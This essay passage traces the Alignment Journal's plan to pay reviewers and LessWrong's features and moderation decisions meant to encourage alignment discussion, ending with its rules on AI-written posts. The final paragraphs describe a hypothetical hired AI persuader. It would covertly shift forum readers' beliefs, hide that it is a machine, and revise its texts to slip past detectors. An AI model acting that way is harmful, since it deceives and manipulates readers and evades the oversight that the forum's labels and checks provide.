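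In its plans, the Alignment Journal criticised forums on much the same grounds as the replies to Wei Dai in 2017. It argued that their feedback is uneven and that only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review. To address this, it planned to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible schedule started at $100 plus $20 a page and doubled that amount for an excellent review. It then added $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline, and $300 for a public summary. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early with the summary would earn $1,500.

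The journal expected to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, compared with $50,000 to $200,000 for the research itself. A trial at the 2025 ODYSSEY conference offered about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond to authors afterwards. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the initial speed came from the money and how much from the conference deadline.

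The public summary, or "reviewer abstract", describes an accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Reviewers can sign it, which gives them public credit for their work. The journal also plans to borrow from forums by announcing submissions publicly and letting any researcher volunteer to review one.

Wei Dai's ideal is public criticism, but the journal keeps the discussion confidential and the reviewers anonymous until it accepts a paper, when it publishes their names by default. This should help people who fear looking foolish or offending a senior colleague, but the journal acknowledged that it could also let a reviewer unfairly block a good paper without anyone outside finding out.

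By September the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors, seven advisers and philanthropic funding for its first year. It asks for work that makes a lasting theoretical or conceptual claim and is the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now. It welcomes negative results, but rejects without review surveys that lack deep synthesis and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Even a commenter who had pressed the editors to accept very speculative philosophy admitted that some of the writing they had in mind probably couldn't go in a journal. Much of what people post on forums will therefore earn them no credit from the journal.

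On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open for submissions. It offers reviewers money and recognition, as Wei Dai had hoped organisations might do for comments, and reviewing is the part of its work closest to what he does on forums. Late that month, its website listed four papers under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. It was too early to tell whether payment would attract enough reviewers.

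## Can a forum lower the costs without losing its standards?

The Alignment Journal plans to pay people for careful criticism. LessWrong's staff have mostly used other tools, such as the site's software, its voting rules and their power to turn people away. When Wei Dai made his five suggestions in May 2019, a staff member replied that the team had discussed every area he raised and saw a lot of room for improvement. Some of his suggestions later appeared on the site in modified form, but the staff eventually took the opposite approach to newcomers.

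### Publishing a conversation

Wei Dai's first suggestion was to hold a live conversation and publish it as one unit. Participants would get quick replies, and both would receive the same votes, so neither could lose the debate on upvotes. He also wanted outsiders to see such exchanges. Researchers sometimes moved their disagreements into private chat, as Shah and Turner had, but they rarely posted the transcripts, so nobody else could ask questions or spot an error they shared.

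One commenter proposed that researchers hire a secretary to take notes on their conversations. The notes could leave out names, and the researchers could blame the secretary if a remark later looked foolish. Another commenter relayed the objection that anyone who could summarize such conversations well would soon have more important things to do. The first commenter thought this made the idea better, because the job would train new researchers.

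LessWrong's software later automated part of the secretary's job. For the MIRI Conversations, a 2021 series of debates about AI, people talked mostly on the chat service Discord, and someone then had to move the text laboriously into LessWrong's editor. *[New LW Feature] "Debates"* introduced a feature, inspired by the series, for holding debates on the site itself. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) then introduced a way for every user to publish a conversation among a few invited people. It expected this to feel easier than writing a post, because each participant explains things to one particular person instead of to anyone who might read it.

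People also need someone to talk to, so on 16 November 2023 the team launched a matching page, described in *New LessWrong feature*, where users ticked the names of people they wanted to have a dialogue with. The other person saw the tick only if they had ticked back, so no one had to refuse openly. The page also listed the people whose writing the user had upvoted most in the past 18 months.

According to a prediction-market question about LessWrong's 2024 survey, only 20% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they knew how to use dialogues, although the team had promoted the feature heavily. That figure doesn't show whether people who tried dialogues found them easier, or whether they included any of the researchers whose absence Wei Dai had noticed. A published dialogue also doesn't help someone whose main fear is leaving a record of being wrong.

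### Shortening the discussion afterwards

In the 2019 discussion of forum participation, Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team predicted that within a year the team would make a serious effort to simplify and reward distillation. Someone who checked when the date came had the impression that little had happened.

One of Arnold's colleagues replied that he had tried several interfaces for distilling comment threads directly, but all were too clunky and messy to use. He concluded that a larger step of synthesis was necessary. The team was instead building a tagging system that would grow into a wiki with summaries of existing work, publishing edited transcripts, and organising debates. The person who had checked pointed out that a transcript of a talk is not a summary of a discussion, and debaters have little time to think before they answer. Arnold agreed that his prediction about tools for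 distilling comments had failed, but said the team had put a lot of effort into distillation in general, including a review of posts from 2018.

The team had also summarized the comments on several posts by hand, then forgotten to publish the summaries. One was published because of this exchange. Software could collect a discussion in one place, but at the time a person still had to decide which parts mattered.

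Other commenters on the retreat post wanted to change what people posted. One had noticed that finished music on Reddit gets few comments while requests for help get more, and thought finished research results had the same problem. Another saw question threads as a good excuse to guess in public. Someone else pointed to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where an upvote on a question earns its author 10 points and a downvote takes away 2. One upvote and five downvotes therefore add up to zero, rather than the −4 they would total if every vote counted equally.

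### Separating disagreement from disapproval

Wei Dai's second suggestion was to disable downvotes on the Alignment Forum. A later commenter in his thread complained that people used votes as "boos" and "yays", which were a poor guide to whether something was worth engaging with. The commenter wanted voting to require more from the voter.

LessWrong kept downvotes but added a separate vote for agreement to all new comment threads in June 2022, after an experiment in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022). Suppose ten people find a comment useful, but seven of them disagree with it. If those seven downvote it and the other three upvote it, the comment scores −4. With two votes, it can score +10 for karma and −4 for agreement. The commenter still learns that most readers disagree, but doesn't conclude that the comment was worthless.

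This works only if voters decide whether to recommend a comment separately from whether they agree with it. One user who really liked the feature was frustrated that people didn't always do so. Another said that, all else equal, they did want to recommend a comment more if they agreed with it, so agreement will affect both scores even when people vote carefully. Someone who proposed the system for the Effective Altruism Forum noted that LessWrong users had complained that it was visually confusing and that it was unclear what "agreeing" with a comment meant.

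A second vote also doesn't change who is voting. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka wrote that he thought the people still voting by about the third level of replies in a long dispute were almost all moderators or a few very active users, and that their votes carried a lot of weight. An author could easily mistake the scores for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka doesn't look at individual votes and wasn't confident that he was right. If he was, authors who feel they have lost a debate are often reacting to the views of very few people.

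### Showing authors their readers

Nobody in the thread took up Wei Dai's third suggestion, to show authors how many times people had read a post, but a separate LessWrong discussion about how to get more comments covered similar ideas. One person there proposed signed upvotes, because "Wei Dai liked my post" is much more encouraging than a score that has risen by 4. Someone else replied that signed votes made them nervous, because they might endorse something that turned out to be wrong, and when they didn't sign, people might wonder why.

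A staff member was wary of pursuing more comments for their own sake. He didn't want researchers to spend all day on LessWrong, and said that features like the old site's display of a user's karma on every page could make it addictive. The person who had asked for more growth wanted the site to be somewhat more addictive. They said they would like to feel motivated to read an alignment post and write a clever comment, but didn't expect enough upvotes and replies to bother.

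### Leaving an exchange

The fourth suggestion was an earlier feature request to let people respond to a comment with a couple of clicks. Dai told Shah that this would help both people who felt ignored and people who felt obliged to answer criticism they didn't find useful. In 2023 LessWrong added reactions, small labelled icons that make it easy to acknowledge a comment without writing a reply. One user worried about the direction this was taking the site, because they liked that people on LessWrong wrote in complete sentences.

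A commenter in the 2019 thread had drafted such a sentence, saying that the criticism was reasonable but not very relevant and that no detailed response would follow, but wasn't sure whether it would seem rude. Neither a sentence nor an icon helps much if bystanders conclude from a short reply that the author has no good answer. LessWrong's longest argument about moderation came to be about what an author owes a critic.

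### Critics and authors

Sabien compared persistent critics to Socrates, who asked other people to explain themselves and seldom defended a position of his own. Sabien thought a community needs one or two such people, but that if many imitate them, the most sensitive authors leave, critics make up a larger share of those who remain, and the next most sensitive authors leave too. He was building on a comment by the user Vaniver, who recalled asking authors what would get them to write more on LessWrong. According to Vaniver, they said harsh comments were a huge drawback, and the commenter they complained about most didn't write posts.

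Habryka guessed that a reply most readers would accept takes about five times as long to write as the criticism it answers. At that rate, a critic who spends ten minutes on each of six posts creates five hours of work for their authors.

Others denied that criticism is a lesser contribution. One wrote, in an essay responding to Sabien, that it was hard to see why someone who had never written a post would be a worse commenter for it. In the discussion below the essay, one person said that a post typically takes 10 to 100 times as much effort as a comment and that the attempt deserves some credit. Another replied that only useful work deserves credit, and cited a comment of more than 3,000 words by the essayist Gwern that had 328 karma. Some comments are clearly worth more than most posts, but this doesn't settle whether a steady stream of short objections is useful enough to justify the burden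 on authors.

Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter who helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, took the strictest position. He held that an author must always answer simple requests for a definition or an example, and that readers should interpret silence as ignorance. He didn't consider such a request an attack or a criticism, because the author of a sound post could answer it and the matter would end there.

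The staff rejected this obligation, and much of the dispute depends on whether authors have it. If readers don't hold silence against an author, the author can ignore useless questions and benefit from good ones. Otherwise, every question takes up the author's time, whether or not it is any good. Habryka thought the staff's statements on the matter did little to help, since most authors had never seen them.

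### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

LessWrong had tried milder measures. In 2018, *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* announced that authors with enough karma could ban users from commenting on their posts. After a long conflict between Achmiz and Sabien in 2023, the moderators suspended both until they had negotiated terms. The moderators described the two in *moderation notes re recent said duncan threads* as possibly the most complained-about users since the relaunch. They then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months.

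In July 2025 an author banned Achmiz from his posts, and Achmiz and others called the author a coward. Wei Dai then argued that authors should not have this power, though six years earlier he had listed harsh criticism as a disincentive. The two positions are compatible, since a ban spares the author an unpleasant critic but also deprives readers of the criticism. One opponent of author bans proposed that authors mute comments and flag them for moderators instead. A defender of the bans said they wouldn't want to use LessWrong if they couldn't ban annoying commenters from their own posts.

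The following month, Habryka banned Achmiz from the site for three years. He said he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. He complained that Achmiz's questions implied a harsh judgment of the author, which Achmiz then denied making. Habryka feared that LessWrong would become a place where people only sneer, but also that it would become like LinkedIn, where nobody says anything bad about a colleague. He credited Achmiz with protecting the site from the second outcome.

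Habryka justified the severity with an argument from the economics of crime. If an offence brings a gain of G and the chance of getting caught is p, the punishment deters only if the offender loses more than G/p when caught. With a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of getting caught, the loss must be more than 10. The argument depends on moderators being able to recognize the offence. When a question could be either hostile or sincere, they will sometimes punish someone who asked sincerely, and a heavier penalty makes that mistake do more harm.

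The argument continued after the ban. In a comment on the announcement, one user wrote that people can be candid and critical without being unpleasant, and that those who think otherwise have a "skill issue". On 30 May 2026, a friend of Achmiz published *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, which praises him as wise like Socrates, because he knows what he doesn't know. It also argues that nobody has refuted LessWrong's founding values. Vaniver replied that he had never set out to refute them and only ranked them a little differently, and that good conduct does not excuse failing to reach the right answer.

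Both sides rely on people's recollections, and nobody has counted the good posts that harsh comments prevented or the errors they caught. Habryka's most useful evidence supports both sides. When he asked people about LessWrong's culture, more than half the time they described it either as a place that forces you to get your arguments together or as one where commenters tear apart some minor point. Achmiz's comments were often behind both impressions. If so, banning him probably made posting more pleasant but also removed some useful scrutiny.

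### Newcomers

Wei Dai's last suggestion was to criticize new users less and engage with them more positively. In 2019 a staff member guessed that some alignment researchers had come to LessWrong, seen many posts irrelevant to them, and left. He was considering an alignment-only section, though he admitted that having both an "Alignment Forum" and an "Alignment Subforum" would be awkward.

Joining the Alignment Forum remained confusing. In 2021 a researcher complained that applicants heard nothing back, and that a moderator had said nobody was currently responsible for promoting people to membership. The researcher called the process a "waiting-and-hoping game", and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum. He also expected colleagues to react badly to an AI safety forum that they could reach only through a site about rationality. The leader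 of the forum's team explained that staff didn't respond to applications, and that a member was more like a curator than an author.

The team's leader answered that anyone could post on LessWrong and get replies at once, which few journals offer. He turned down trial memberships because people hate losing something they have had. He said that explaining every decision not to promote a post or comment would take two or three full-time staff. But he said authors could message the team if nobody had promoted their post after a day, and would get a straight answer within 24 hours. He was handling one or two such requests a month and could handle ten times as many. The researcher hadn't known about the site's chat button. So at least part of the barrier was poor communication, which the forum could fix without lowering its standards.

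By 2025 LessWrong had a different problem with newcomers. A staff member reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts, apparently written by AI, in which they claimed to have discovered some emergent process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's figures suggested an average closer to eight a day, up from less than one. When one user ran a quick test by asking chatbots where to publish such material, all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions.

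Moderators review a new user's first contributions before they appear. On a typical morning they had about 30 new users to process, so giving each one ten minutes of friendly advice would take five hours a day. One of their stated principles is that "old users are owed explanations, new users are (mostly) not". This is nearly the opposite of what Wei Dai asked for, and researchers posting for the first time go through the same review.

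### Machine-written posts and hired persuaders

In March 2026 LessWrong tightened its rules on AI writing for all users. Under the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), authors must put text that an AI wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block, even if a person edited it afterwards. Light AI editing and help with research are exempt. Software rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI writing, and it now checks established users as well as new ones. The previous rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, asked authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text. They also made an exception for an AI agent with little-known information that it believed would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

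The staff want the labels because readers treat a post as testimony. If someone asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, the author shouldn't have to admit that an AI wrote it and that they don't really believe it. One moderator was more worried than his colleagues and wanted the AI-written blocks to look like quotations, so that people skimming a post wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words.

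The policy can also discourage good authors. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, dictates drafts, has an AI turn them into prose and then edits the result. He thought the rules would force him to label several of his widely read posts as AI output, and said he would have broken the rules or published elsewhere. Staff told him that his method was fine and that his posts scored 0.0 on their detector. But effort was the most common reason people gave Wei Dai for not writing. AI can reduce that effort, and a rule that makes authors wary of using it brings some of the effort back.

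In 2019, Wei Dai warned of a different problem, that of an AI that people could hire to scan forums and write posts or replies that shifted readers' beliefs in a chosen direction. He asked whether LessWrong was preparing for it, and nobody in the thread answered. One commenter on the 2026 rules thought their purpose was to keep out poor AI writing, and that catching bots played no real part in them. Labels work only if posters are honest, which a hired persuader would not be, and its owner could revise each text until it passed a detector. The automatic rejection the staff announced applies to posts, but much of a persuader's work would be in replies.

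Arguing hard for a view would not give such a persuader away either, because people on LessWrong argue for their views all the time. It would only have to hide that it was a machine with a paying client.
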